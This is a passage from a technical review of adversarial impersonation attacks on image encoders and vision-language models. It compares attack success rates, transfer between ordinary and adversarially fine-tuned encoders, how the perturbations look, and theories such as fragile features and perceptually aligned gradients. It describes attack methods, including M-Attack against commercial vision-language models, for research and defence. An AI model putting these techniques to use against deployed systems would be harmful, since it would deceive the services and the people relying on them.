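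| Network used to compute the attack | Ordinary victim | Adversarially trained victim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Computing the attack on an adversarially trained network improved it by 6 points against ordinary victims and by 35 points against adversarially trained ones. A company that fine-tunes its private encoder may therefore be well protected against attacks computed on ordinary public encoders, but much less protected against attacks computed on fine-tuned ones.

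Awad and colleagues also attribute this to shared features. In their example, an adversarially trained network identifies an ostrich in a picture by its head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relies more on feather texture and parts of the background. The example fits the explanation, but a few such pictures are weak evidence for a general cause.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no consistent relationship between a classifier's robustness and how well attacks made using it transferred to other classifiers. The study ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by robustness, chose representatives from each tenth of the ranking and tried nine attacks. The correlations were between −0.5 and 0.5. This result is compatible with the other two studies. All 68 classifiers already had some defence, so the comparison leaves out the step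 from no defence to a little, where Springer and colleagues found the largest gain. A relationship that rises and then falls can also produce a correlation near zero.

Only Springer and colleagues tested whether a matched embedding carries over from one network to another, and they computed the attacks on networks trained as classifiers. It is uncertain whether CLIP or DINO encoders fine-tuned with FARE would work equally well for computing such attacks. FARE's training limit of 4/255 per pixel value allows perturbations of Euclidean length up to about 6. That is beyond the range where transfer to ordinary networks peaked, although per-pixel and Euclidean limits are not directly comparable. If the same pattern holds, attacks computed on these encoders would transfer better to other fine-tuned encoders than to ordinary ones.

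## What the perturbations look like

An impersonation rate includes every altered cat image that passes as a dog, whether the alteration looks like speckles or like part of a dog's face. Someone has to look at the images to tell the two apart. Most of the evidence on how the perturbations look comes from researchers describing their own example images, so it is less firm than the success rates.

### The altered cats and dogs

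Petrov and Kwiatkowska show examples of the attack on all their encoders except AMDIM. For each encoder, they show a row of cat images, the same images altered to match the embeddings of dogs, a row of dog images, and those images altered to match the embeddings of cats. Every attack ran for 50 steps with the larger budget, 0.10.

For the six ordinary convolutional encoders shown, the perturbations look like noise. For the three fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2, Petrov and Kwiatkowska describe them as more "semantic", and in some cases as resembling features of the target's class. The perturbations against fine-tuned versions of MoCo v3 did not look more semantic than those against the original MoCo v3, and they looked less semantic than those against fine-tuned MoCo v2.

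These claims differ in strength. A change could look semantic because it forms smooth shapes or patches of fur, without making the cat look any more like a dog. Only the remark about the target's class suggests that something of the target is visible, and Petrov and Kwiatkowska don't say how many pictures it applies to. That remark is also about the class rather than the individual animal, so a bulldog's nose on a cat would fit it even if the target was a poodle.

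Petrov and Kwiatkowska themselves judged the pictures, presumably knowing which encoder each one came from, and report no test with other viewers. Each encoder's examples also include only pictures that its probe classified correctly, so the animals differ between encoders, and a reader can't always compare encoders on the same picture.

They suggest that a human auditor could detect the distortions in the attacks on fine-tuned encoders, but they did not test this. Noticing a distortion is easier than recognising a dog in it, and at a budget of 0.10, an auditor might well notice the noise in the other pictures too. To support the suggestion, they would need to show that auditors catch more of the attacks on fine-tuned encoders than on ordinary ones.

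The MoCo v3 pictures are evidence that adversarial fine-tuning does not always make the target visible. Long attacks succeeded more often against the fine-tuned versions of MoCo v3 than against any other encoder in the study, but they did not produce the semantic changes seen with MoCo v2. The embeddings of these versions were also much easier to move than those of fine-tuned MoCo v2. In this small comparison, the semantic changes appeared only where the embedding was hard to move.

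### Matching a target with no limit on the change

The contrast is much clearer when the attacker can change the picture as much as they like. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tried this on two versions of the classifier ResNet-50, using its last layer before classification as the embedding. One version was trained normally, and the other was trained adversarially from scratch with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 3. A perturbation of length 3, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each pixel value by about two levels.

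The main experiments used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs, cats, frogs and birds. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 98.0% to 92.4% but raised accuracy under attacks of length 3 from 4.7% to 81.9%.

Engstrom and colleagues took random pairs of pictures and altered one of each pair to bring its embedding as close as possible to the other's. This is the objective of an impersonation attack, but they allowed 10,000 steps and a perturbation of length up to 1,000. Turning a 224 by 224 picture from black to white changes it by a length of only 388, so the limit on length had no effect.

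With the ordinary network, the altered picture usually still looked like the source, even though its embedding was nearly the same as the target's. With the adversarially trained network, the altered picture looked like the target, whichever source the attack started from. It had the target's main features but was not an exact copy. The results on the full ImageNet dataset were similar.

A small budget is not needed to explain why Petrov and Kwiatkowska's pictures show noise instead of a visible target. Their budget might have prevented the attack from drawing a dog, but Engstrom and colleagues' attack on the ordinary network was free to change the whole picture and still left the source looking much the same.

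Engstrom and colleagues also started from random noise instead of a photograph. Attacking the adversarially trained network again produced recognisable versions of the targets, while attacking the ordinary one produced nothing meaningful. The adversarially trained network gave recognisable results even when the target was an artificial pattern or came from an ImageNet class outside the nine used in training, so the attack was not just drawing a generic dog or frog that the network had learned to classify.

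### Halfway pictures and single features

An impersonation attack with a budget often stops well short of the target's embedding, so it is useful to know what pictures look like partway. For a source x and a target t, Engstrom and colleagues calculated the mixed embedding

λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(t),

where λ runs from 0 to 1, and searched for a picture whose embedding matched it. At λ = 0.5, the mixed embedding is halfway between the two.

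With the adversarially trained network, the series of pictures changed plausibly from one subject into the other. The search started from pixel-by-pixel blends of the two photographs, which look like double exposures with both subjects faintly visible. The ordinary network's pictures still looked much like these blends, so the search could match the mixed embedding without replacing the double exposure with a coherent subject.

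They also raised one number in the embedding at a time. In the adversarially trained network, raising each number they examined produced a consistent visible pattern, whether they started from a photograph or from noise. By stopping as soon as the chosen number exceeded all the others, they could add stripes or red limbs to a photograph and leave the rest recognisable. In the ordinary network, the same procedure often produced patterns with no clear meaning, or left the picture looking like its starting point.

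Researchers who visualise ordinary networks often get clearer images by randomly shifting or rotating the image during the search. Engstrom and colleagues tried this on VGG16, an older network that tends to give good visualisations. The images improved but were still much harder to interpret than those from the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which did not need the random shifts and rotations.

### What remains visible under a limit

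Engstrom and colleagues also limited the length of the perturbation. In the ordinary network, a small perturbation could still bring a picture's embedding close to the target's. In the adversarially trained network, they got a close match only when the limit was much larger than 3, the length used in training. Even under tight limits, when the match was poor, the altered pictures showed some of the target's main features.

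On such a network, traces of the target can therefore appear in the picture long before the embeddings match, even when the attack fails by the remaining-distance score.

These limited attacks are the experiments by Engstrom and colleagues that most resemble the altered cats and dogs. For a 224 by 224 picture, a budget of 0.05 per pixel value permits a perturbation of length up to 19.4, and a budget of 0.10 permits 38.8, about 6 and 13 times the length Engstrom and colleagues used to train their network. If fine-tuned MoCo v2 behaves similarly, Petrov and Kwiatkowska's budget was large enough to produce traces of a dog but too small to produce a complete match. That fits their description, although the two studies used different training methods.

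The evidence for the unlimited attacks is somewhat stronger than the evidence for the cats and dogs, because Engstrom and colleagues picked the source and target pictures at random and the difference is large. But they too relied on their own inspection, which doesn't show how often other people or independent models would recognise a target.

### Rebuilding a photograph from grey

Engstrom and colleagues' networks were both classifiers trained with labels. In 2025, Croce and colleagues found a similar contrast with adversarially fine-tuned encoders. They used feature inversion, a search for a picture whose embedding matches that of a given photograph. Feature inversion has the same goal as an impersonation attack, but starts from a grey picture with a little random noise instead of a photograph of something else.

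The search ran for 500 steps to raise the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. It could change the grey picture by a Euclidean distance of up to 100, about two and a half times what a per-pixel budget of 0.10 permits. Feature inversion can therefore show which visible features the search recovers when the budget is large and the starting picture contains no other subject, but not how much of a dog would appear on a cat under a small budget.

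With ordinary CLIP, the result was noise. With CLIP fine-tuned with FARE, the search recovered the photograph's subjects, colours and layout, and even small pieces of text, from an embedding of only 640 numbers. The pictures from CLIP fine-tuned with TeCoA were slightly sharper.

Starting from different random noise changed minor details. Some of the rebuilt pictures were mirror images of the original or had shifted slightly, but the subject stayed the same. The embedding seems to preserve what the photograph shows better than its exact layout.

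DINO fine-tuned with FARE also gave pictures with features of the original, but often broken up into square patches. Croce and colleagues suspect the architecture causes this, because their DINO encoder is a transformer that divides each picture into squares, while the CLIP version they used was convolutional. A picture can therefore show the target and still contain obvious artefacts.

Croce and colleagues also compared 100 photographs with their rebuilt versions using the embeddings of several encoders. The table gives the average cosine similarity.

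| Encoder used to rebuild the photograph | Measured by CLIP | Measured by CLIP with TeCoA | Measured by CLIP with FARE | Measured by DINO | Measured by DINO with FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| CLIP with FARE | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| DINO | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| DINO with FARE | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

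Pictures made by attacking an encoder score nearly perfectly on that same encoder, so its score can't show whether they resemble the photograph. The pictures made against ordinary CLIP look like noise, and they score 0.99 on CLIP but 0.07 on DINO. Pictures made against the fine-tuned versions of CLIP score much higher on DINO, and they also look more like the photograph.

Comparisons are safer within a column than within a row, because some encoders give unrelated pictures higher similarity scores than others do. CLIP with TeCoA, for example, gives 0.64 even to ordinary CLIP's noise. The scores measure similarity between embeddings, so they don't show that an independent judge could name the subject.

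Another test used a sentence as the target instead of a photograph. Ordinary CLIP again produced mostly noise, while the fine-tuned versions produced recognisable features of what the sentence described, including well-known paintings and public figures. These pictures looked less realistic than those rebuilt from photographs.

### Coloured dots on a white canvas

An almost blank picture can match a target's embedding. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started with a white canvas and changed one randomly chosen pixel value at a time to a random new value, keeping each change only if it brought the embedding closer to the target. After 50,000 attempts, the canvas had scattered coloured dots that they thought looked nothing like the target.

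The method needs only a score for how similar the picture is to the target, not gradients. An attack counted as a success if the encoder ranked the intended target first among 1,000 candidates.

| Encoder and type of target | Intended target ranked first | Pixel values changed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, sentence naming an ImageNet class | 94.1% | 0.29% |
| CLIP, captions of a photograph from Flickr30k | 87.6% | 0.28% |
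| CLIP, image target from ImageNet | 27.8% | 0.34% |
| CLIP, image target from Flickr30k | 41.2% | 0.36% |
| DINOv3, average embedding of 50 pictures of an ImageNet class | 85.8% | 0.61% |

The 94.1% success rate with CLIP is for matching a sentence. When the target was an image, as in an impersonation attack, the success rate with CLIP was less than half that. DINOv3's 85.8% comes from a test closer to an impersonation attack because it involved only images, but the target was the average of a class rather than one chosen picture.

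When Gupta and colleagues changed the same number of values at random, the intended target came first only 0.1% of the time, the same as guessing. With the right dots, the canvas's average similarity to the sentence for its class was 0.33 in CLIP, higher than the 0.27 for real photographs of that class.

A perturbation that changes less than 1% of pixel values can still be large, because this attack can change each of those values by any amount, up to the full range from white to black. The attacks on the cats and dogs could change every value, but only a little. For CLIP's class sentences, 0.29% of 150,528 values is about 437. If all of them changed by the full range, the perturbation would have a length of √437, or about 21. For DINOv3, the corresponding maximum is about 30. A per-pixel budget of 0.05 permits a length of up to 19.4, so the total change may be similar. Here it is concentrated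 in a few dots, which a viewer would notice at once but could not read as a picture of anything.

The dotted canvases were also fragile. On a sample of 64 targets, ordinary JPEG compression cut the success rate from 93.8% to 14.1% for CLIP's class sentences and from 82.8% to zero for DINOv3. Cropping to the central 90% of the picture cut the success rate to 4.7% for both. Canvases made for one model almost never worked on the other.

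The attack's success also depends on the white canvas. Starting from a black canvas, the success rate was 35.3% for CLIP's class sentences and 69.4% for DINOv3. Starting from random noise, it was no better than guessing. Gupta and colleagues did not start from photographs of other subjects, so their results don't show that a few dots could make these encoders represent a photograph of a cat as a dog.

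The tests used only ordinary encoders of several sizes, none with adversarial fine-tuning. Against a fine-tuned encoder, the same search might still succeed with meaningless dots, start to produce something recognisable, or fail. Failure alone would be weak evidence that the encoder resists attack, because trying random changes one at a time is a much cruder search than following gradients.

### Exceptions to the pattern

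Adversarial training usually makes the target visible, but fine-tuned MoCo v3 is an exception. Some ordinary networks also produce visible targets. Sabour and colleagues found traces of the target in small pictures and handwritten digits once they allowed large enough changes. More recent experiments have done the same with photographs by requiring the altered picture to meet several conditions at once.

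Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, studied metamers, which are different pictures that produce nearly the same numbers inside a network. They started from a nearly uniform grey picture and changed it over 40,000 steps to match a photograph's numbers in several networks, switching to another network every ten steps. The size of the change was practically unlimited.

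The experiments matched activations at three depths. The deepest was 80% of the way through each network, short of the final embedding, so more of the photograph's visual detail may have survived than in a standard impersonation attack. The table summarises the results at that depth.

| Networks matched | Appearance of the pictures |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | Mostly unrecognisable |
| Four ordinary convolutional networks | Recognisable, with some noise |
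| Three adversarially trained convolutional networks | Clear and recognisable, with a checkerboard pattern in light areas such as the sky |
| Four ordinary transformers | Neither natural nor recognisable |
| Four adversarially trained transformers | Clear and natural, but other networks recognised them poorly |

The target can be visible even without adversarial training, as it was with the ordinary convolutional networks, but matching several networks may not have the same effect under a small budget. When Lukas and colleagues limited changes to 8/255 per pixel value with this group, the matches became much less effective and other networks often misclassified the pictures.

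Croce and colleagues got a similar result from a single ordinary CLIP encoder. They adjusted a picture so that the average embedding of 32 randomly altered copies matched a sentence. The copies had different colours or positions, or missing patches. The resulting pictures were interpretable, although the fine-tuned versions of CLIP gave better ones with less fine noise. Because they matched an average over altered copies, this does not show that a standard attack on the embedding of a single picture would produce anything visible.

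The adversarially trained transformers seem to be a different kind of exception, because their pictures looked natural but scored poorly for recognition. The scores came from other networks, though, and Lukas and colleagues point out that networks can misclassify pictures that people still identify easily. They also describe the pictures from both adversarially trained groups as close reconstructions of the original photographs. The low scores are therefore good evidence that other networks can fail to recognise natural-looking pictures, but they don't show that people would fail to recognise the target.

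## Why some encoders yield noise and others visible features

Petrov and Kwiatkowska did not test why fine-tuning made the perturbations look more semantic for MoCo v2 but not for MoCo v3. Other researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right. Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from classifiers, so it applies to encoders only indirectly.

### Faint patterns that add up

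An ordinary encoder responds to many faint pixel patterns, whose effects on the embedding add up. The attacker follows the gradient towards the pixel changes that move the embedding most for their size. If faint patterns move it more than ears or fur do, the attack will use those patterns instead of drawing an ear. On this account, nearly any source image should have images close to it whose embeddings almost match the target's, and most of the perturbations that produce them should show nothing recognisable.

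Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how varied such images are. They started from random noise and changed it until its cosine similarity to a sentence such as "a photo of a bedroom" reached 0.6 in ordinary CLIP. Photographs that fit a vague sentence usually reach only about 0.3, and plain noise about 0.25. They then calculated the participation ratio of the resulting images,

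(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if the images vary in a single direction, and equals the number of directions if they vary equally in all of them. For pictures with 150,528 values, it was above 135,000 for CLIP's matching images but only about 20 for real photographs. A string of random letters gave about the same result as a meaningful sentence.

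The search could therefore reach a very high similarity while keeping most of the noise it started from. The participation ratio doesn't measure how close a matching image is to a given photograph, so Salvatore and colleagues estimated that distance with a simplified model in which the matching images fill an ellipsoid. With pictures of 3,072 values, the expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grew from a few dimensions to all of them. The square root of 50 is about 7, which is four times the longest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows for pictures of that size. The model predicts the direction of the effect correctly but doesn't explain why real attacks need such small perturbations.

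Across 18 networks, those whose matching images varied in fewer directions were more accurate under attack. In these networks, pictures were also farther from their matching images. Even the most robust networks accepted far more varied images than people would. Only the few classes with the least varied images agreed at all with human perception, so a network can become more robust and still accept images in which people recognize nothing.

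However, counting directions cannot explain the effect of fine-tuning. Both before and after fine-tuning, an embedding of 2,048 numbers leaves at least 148,480 independent directions in which a very small change to the picture has practically no effect on the embedding. But fine-tuning can change which of the remaining directions move the embedding most.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that a network learns to respond to faint patterns because they help it classify pictures. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from a picture x. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every picture. A fragile, or "non-robust",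 feature is useful on unaltered pictures but not under attack.

To show that such features exist in real photographs, they ran a relabelling experiment. They took a picture of, say, a dog, changed it slightly so that an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat", which was wrong to a human eye. They then trained a new classifier on a set of these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

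| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get about 10% on either dataset. The last row is the strongest evidence. Its labels follow a fixed rule, so every dog might become a "cat" and every cat a "frog", and a classifier that learned from the visible animals would get the unaltered test pictures wrong. The researcher Gabriel Goh showed in a reply that with random labels, a little visible information about the new class can leak into the training pictures. Leakage is a less likely explanation when the labels are fixed, because the visible content points to the wrong class.

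Another of their experiments is closer to impersonation. They started from a randomly chosen picture, changed it to match a second picture's embedding, and gave the result the second picture's label. With an ordinary network, the results mostly still looked like the starting pictures, but a new classifier trained on them did well on unaltered test pictures. That classifier had almost no resistance to attack. With an adversarially trained network, a new classifier trained on the results without adversarial training was accurate and fairly resistant. Both findings held for new classifiers with a different architecture. The noise from an impersonation attack can therefore contain information about the target's class that another network can learn but a viewer can't see.

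Ilyas and colleagues also derived how adversarial training changes the gradient when the two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points. In this model, an ordinary classifier weights each direction by the difference between the classes divided by the variance within them. Suppose the classes differ by 1 in a visible direction with variance 1, and by 0.1 in a faint direction with variance 0.001. The weights are 1 and 100, so the gradient points almost entirely along the faint direction. Adversarial training on the same data has the same effect as increasing the variances. At one strength, their formula turns 1 and 0.001 into about 2.6 and 1.03, so the weights become 0.38 and 0.10 and the gradient mostly follows the visible direction.

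### Objections to fragile features

Some successful perturbations don't use fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and that a new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", or blind spots in one network's weights. Sabour and colleagues' attacks on networks with random weights are further evidence, because those networks had learned no features from data.

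Sabour and colleagues and Springer and colleagues both found that impersonation noise made for one network seldom impersonates the target in other ordinary networks. This suggests that the noise does not consist mainly of features that any network learns from photographs. The relabelling results can still be right if different networks rely on sets of fragile features that only partly overlap. Consistent with this, Ilyas and colleagues found that attacks transferred best to the architectures that learned most from the relabelled pictures.

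The main reply concerns networks that learn without labels, such as MoCo. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the embedding-matching method with supervised classifiers to build sets of robust and fragile images. They trained new networks on each set in different ways and tested them with linear probes. The table gives each probe's accuracy as a fraction of the accuracy from the same kind of training on the original images.

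| Dataset and training method | Robust features | Fragile features |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, with labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |

Fragile features were much less useful without labels. The paper gives their lowest score on Tiny-ImageNet as 0.134, which conflicts with the 0.074 it also reports, but both are very low. Li and colleagues conclude that these features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. They also found that attacks rarely transferred between networks trained in different ways.

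This weakens the claim that fragile features are a property of the photographs alone. Li and colleagues tested only whether contrastive encoders could use a supervised classifier's fragile features, so MoCo may still have fragile features of its own. Contrastive training may also miss the classifier's features because it has no labels pointing to them, and because cropping and recolouring may destroy them. A more direct test would be to extract features from MoCo itself with an impersonation attack and check whether a second contrastive encoder can learn from them.

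### Gradients that follow visible content

A network has perceptually aligned gradients if following them towards a class adds features people associate with that class. In an impersonation attack, such gradients should make parts of the target appear. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found them in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing as well as by adversarial training, so they seem to come with robustness however a classifier achieves it.

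In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation that treats natural images as a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pictures. A small change along the surface gives another plausible photograph, perhaps with a slightly longer ear, while a change off it adds something photographs don't normally contain, such as speckle. They call a network off-manifold robust if it responds less to changes off the surface than to changes along it.

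For very small changes, they prove that this is equivalent to having gradients that lie along the surface. If u is small random noise of equal strength σ in every direction, the output f changes by about ∇f·u. The average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖² for the full noise and σ²‖∇f_off‖² for the part off the surface, where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient that points off it. Dividing the second by the first gives

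‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²,

which is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the surface. If the share is 0.9, an attacker who follows the gradient makes mostly changes that no natural photograph would show.

The share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the surface is hard to reduce because so many directions lead off it. As a rough illustration, suppose natural images vary in 20 directions out of 150,528. If the gradient is equally strong in every direction, more than 99.9% of its squared length is off the surface. To bring that share down to half, the gradient has to be about 87 times as strong in a typical direction along the surface as in one off it. Reducing an encoder's sensitivity by the same factor in every direction would leave the perturbation's pattern unchanged, though the attacker would need a larger perturbation.

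The proof does not explain why robust training should favour one kind of direction. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the two parts of the training objective conflict only along the surface. Along it, the network must respond to differences between real photographs to classify them, which limits how much training can reduce its sensitivity. Off the surface there is nothing to classify, so the network can become insensitive with little effect on classification. They acknowledge having no rigorous proof of this.

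Their measurements fit this explanation. They trained small classifiers on CIFAR-10 at many strengths and used an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures) to estimate which directions lay along the surface. As training became stronger, sensitivity off the surface fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply. To measure how visible the gradients' content was, they compared the gradients with those of a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic pictures. The similarity was highest at intermediate strengths.

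These experiments used classifiers, and encoders may separate relevant from irrelevant content differently. The lawn behind a dog is irrelevant to a classifier of cats and dogs, but it may be useful to MoCo, which has to tell each photograph from all the others. The perturbation from an impersonation attack on a fine-tuned encoder could then show the target's background or colours as well as its face. This is consistent with the colours and layout in the photographs that Croce and colleagues rebuilt from the embeddings of fine-tuned encoders.

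*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found the same association in face recognition while studying attacks that try to reconstruct a person's face from a trained network. The gradients of more robust networks generally had more recognisable structure, and those of adversarially trained networks showed the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. This evidence comes from example images, but it fits the explanation.

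Visible structure can still differ from what people rely on to categorize images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and Lapid, 2026) compared four robust ImageNet classifiers with 60 people who chose between two categories for each picture. On pictures designed to make other pairs of networks disagree, the classifiers predicted people's answers better than chance but less well than other participants' majority answer did. The same was true of 17 other robust networks. An attack on a robust encoder may therefore add smooth shapes or textures that the encoder associates with dogs but a person does not.

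### Whether aligned gradients bring robustness

If visible gradients were only a side effect of robustness, producing them directly might do nothing to stop an attack. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training classifiers to have aligned gradients without showing them any attacked pictures. They added a penalty to the usual loss for each class:

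1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g_c(x)),

where ∇f_c is the gradient of the network's score for class c, and g_c is a direction that should make the picture look more like that class. Their best source for g_c was a diffusion model. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network.

| Training | Unaltered | Attack of Euclidean length 0.5 | Attack of 8/255 per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
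| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned gradients | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean limit | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, per-pixel limit | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Aligned gradients made models substantially more robust, but less so than adversarial training against the same kind of attack, and they lowered accuracy more on unaltered pictures. A stronger penalty made the changes more visible and the models more robust.

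The benefit also depended on the direction used for g_c. When g_c pointed towards the average picture of a class, accuracy under the Euclidean attack was 47.3% for ResNet-18 but 13.7% for a transformer. Under the per-pixel attack, the transformer's accuracy was 0.17%. With the diffusion model's directions, the same transformer reached 61.0% under the Euclidean attack and 22.1% under the per-pixel attack. Gradients that point roughly towards a class therefore do not guarantee robustness. Ganz and colleagues tested attacks on a classifier's own label, so it is unknown whether their method would make impersonation through an encoder harder.

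### The low-pass test

Petrov and Kwiatkowska's test of fine detail gives some indirect evidence about the encoders. They split each picture into its Fourier components, which are wave patterns of different fineness, and kept those within a radius of 50 of the centre of the spectrum, where the coarsest patterns are. In a 224 by 224 pixel picture, this keeps about 16% of the components and removes any pattern that repeats more often than about every 4.5 pixels. They used a separate linear probe for the filtered pictures.

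The table compares the loss of accuracy with the appearance of the perturbations. The third column gives the loss as a share of each encoder's accuracy on unfiltered pictures.

| Encoder | Loss in points | Loss as a share | Perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 5.2 | 7.7% | Noise |
| MoCo v2, fine-tuned | 1.6–1.8 | 2.7–3.1% | More semantic |
| MoCo with non-semantic negatives | 2.4 | 4.8% | Noise |
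| MoCo v3, fine-tuned | 2.7–3.7 | 4.1–5.4% | No more semantic than before fine-tuning |

The original MoCo v3 lost 5.2 points, so fine-tuning reduced the reliance on fine detail in both encoders. The only encoders whose perturbations looked more semantic also had the smallest losses. This fits all the explanations above, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

MoCo with non-semantic negatives shows that the test has limits. This encoder was trained with extra negative examples that had little meaningful content, but not with attacked pictures. It lost only 2.4 points on the test, yet its perturbations looked like noise, and long impersonation attacks succeeded against it more often than against ordinary MoCo v2. So an encoder that classifies pictures well without fine detail can still respond strongly when an attacker adds some.

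Fine details are also not necessarily fragile features. A faint change in brightness across half a picture is coarse but may be fragile, and a cat's whiskers are fine but visible. Filtering the perturbation instead of the photograph would be a more informative test. If removing the perturbation's finest patterns stopped an attack on ordinary MoCo v2 but not one on the fine-tuned version, that would be direct evidence that fine-tuning shifts attacks towards coarser changes.

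### Architecture and training strength

Fine-tuning made the perturbations semantic for MoCo v2, a convolutional network, but not for MoCo v3, a transformer. Yang and Zhou provide good evidence that a transformer architecture does not in itself prevent an attack from adding recognisable features, though their targets were written descriptions. They attacked transformer versions of CLIP fine-tuned in four ways. At the two larger budgets, an independent classifier detected more evidence of the target in the results than it did after attacks on ordinary CLIP.

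Weak training is a more plausible cause, and Petrov and Kwiatkowska suspect it in MoCo v3. Like fine-tuned MoCo v3, the weakly trained classifiers of Srinivas and colleagues stayed accurate, and their gradients showed little visible content.

The perturbation budget used in training is a poor guide to training strength when methods differ. Yang and Zhou found more evidence of the target with TeCoA, trained at 1/255, than with a FARE encoder labelled 4/255. They could not confirm the FARE encoder's budget, and TeCoA also trains on class labels, which may favour features that a classifier recognises. Isolating the effect of training strength would require fine-tuning copies of one encoder with the same loss at several strengths, then attacking them in the same way. Srinivas and colleagues did this for classifiers, but Yang and Zhou compared finished encoders that differed in several respects.

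### When the attack itself creates visible structure

An attacker can also get visible features from ordinary encoders by requiring the perturbation to work under several conditions at once. M-Attack does this to fool commercial vision-language models whose gradients are unavailable. It matches the embeddings of random crops of the source and target images in several public encoders, with the aim of making the perturbation transfer to the commercial models.

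*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found that gradients from different crops are nearly at right angles. One reason is that transformers are sensitive to small shifts of the image. The paper's improved version of M-Attack therefore averages the gradients from several crops to reduce noise.

Averaging gradients over many crops strengthens the part they share relative to the rest. Suppose each crop's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 10, with the individual parts at right angles to the shared part and to one another. In a single gradient, the shared part makes up about 1% of the squared length. Averaging 100 gradients leaves the shared part at 1 and shrinks the rest to 10/√100 = 1, so the shared part then makes up half of the squared length. Averaging tends to cancel patterns that depend on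 exact pixel positions and keeps those that work in many positions. The patterns that remain are more likely to be visible shapes, although the calculation does not guarantee this.

*VEAttack* (2025) shows a photograph in which M-Attack left word-shaped marks in the sky. VEAttack's own perturbations, computed against a single vision encoder, had no such marks. But VEAttack uses a much smaller perturbation budget and only pushes the embedding away from its original position, while M-Attack moves it towards a target, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of crops or multiple encoders. Better evidence comes from Croce and colleagues and from Lukas and colleagues. They got recognisable pictures from ordinary networks by averaging over altered copies or matching several networks, although they allowed much larger changes.

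Adding more steps alone does not have the same effect. When Yang and Zhou replaced their 20-step attack on FARE with 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 64/255, similarity to the target description rose from 0.38 to 0.54, but the independent classifier detected slightly less evidence of the target.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska used the same attack settings for ordinary and fine-tuned MoCo v2, so attack design cannot explain the contrast between them. But attack design can also affect whether the target is visible in an attacked image, so a visible target alone does not show that the encoder had adversarial fine-tuning.

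## Testing whether the target can be recognised in the attacked image

Researchers can inspect the attacked image themselves, but a firmer test is to measure how often a person or model with no part in the attack recognises the target in it.

### Why the attacked encoder cannot be the judge

Yang and Zhou object that papers on attacks cite the attacked encoder's similarity score as evidence that the image has taken on the target's meaning, even though the attack directly raises that score.

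Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, measured how misleading the score can be. They attacked ImageBind, an encoder that maps pictures, text and sound into one space. They altered 100 ImageNet photographs to match the embeddings of randomly chosen labels, using 7,500 steps of PGD and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The average cosine similarity between a photograph and its target label rose from 0.09 to 0.96, far above the average of 0.29 between unaltered photographs and their correct labels. ImageBind assigned the target label to every attacked photograph.

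They then ran a separate classifier on the photographs. They also fed the embeddings to BindDiffusion, a program that generates a picture from an embedding, and ran the same classifier on the generated pictures.

| Picture shown to the separate classifier | Original label | Target label | Target label in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 85% | 0% | 0% |
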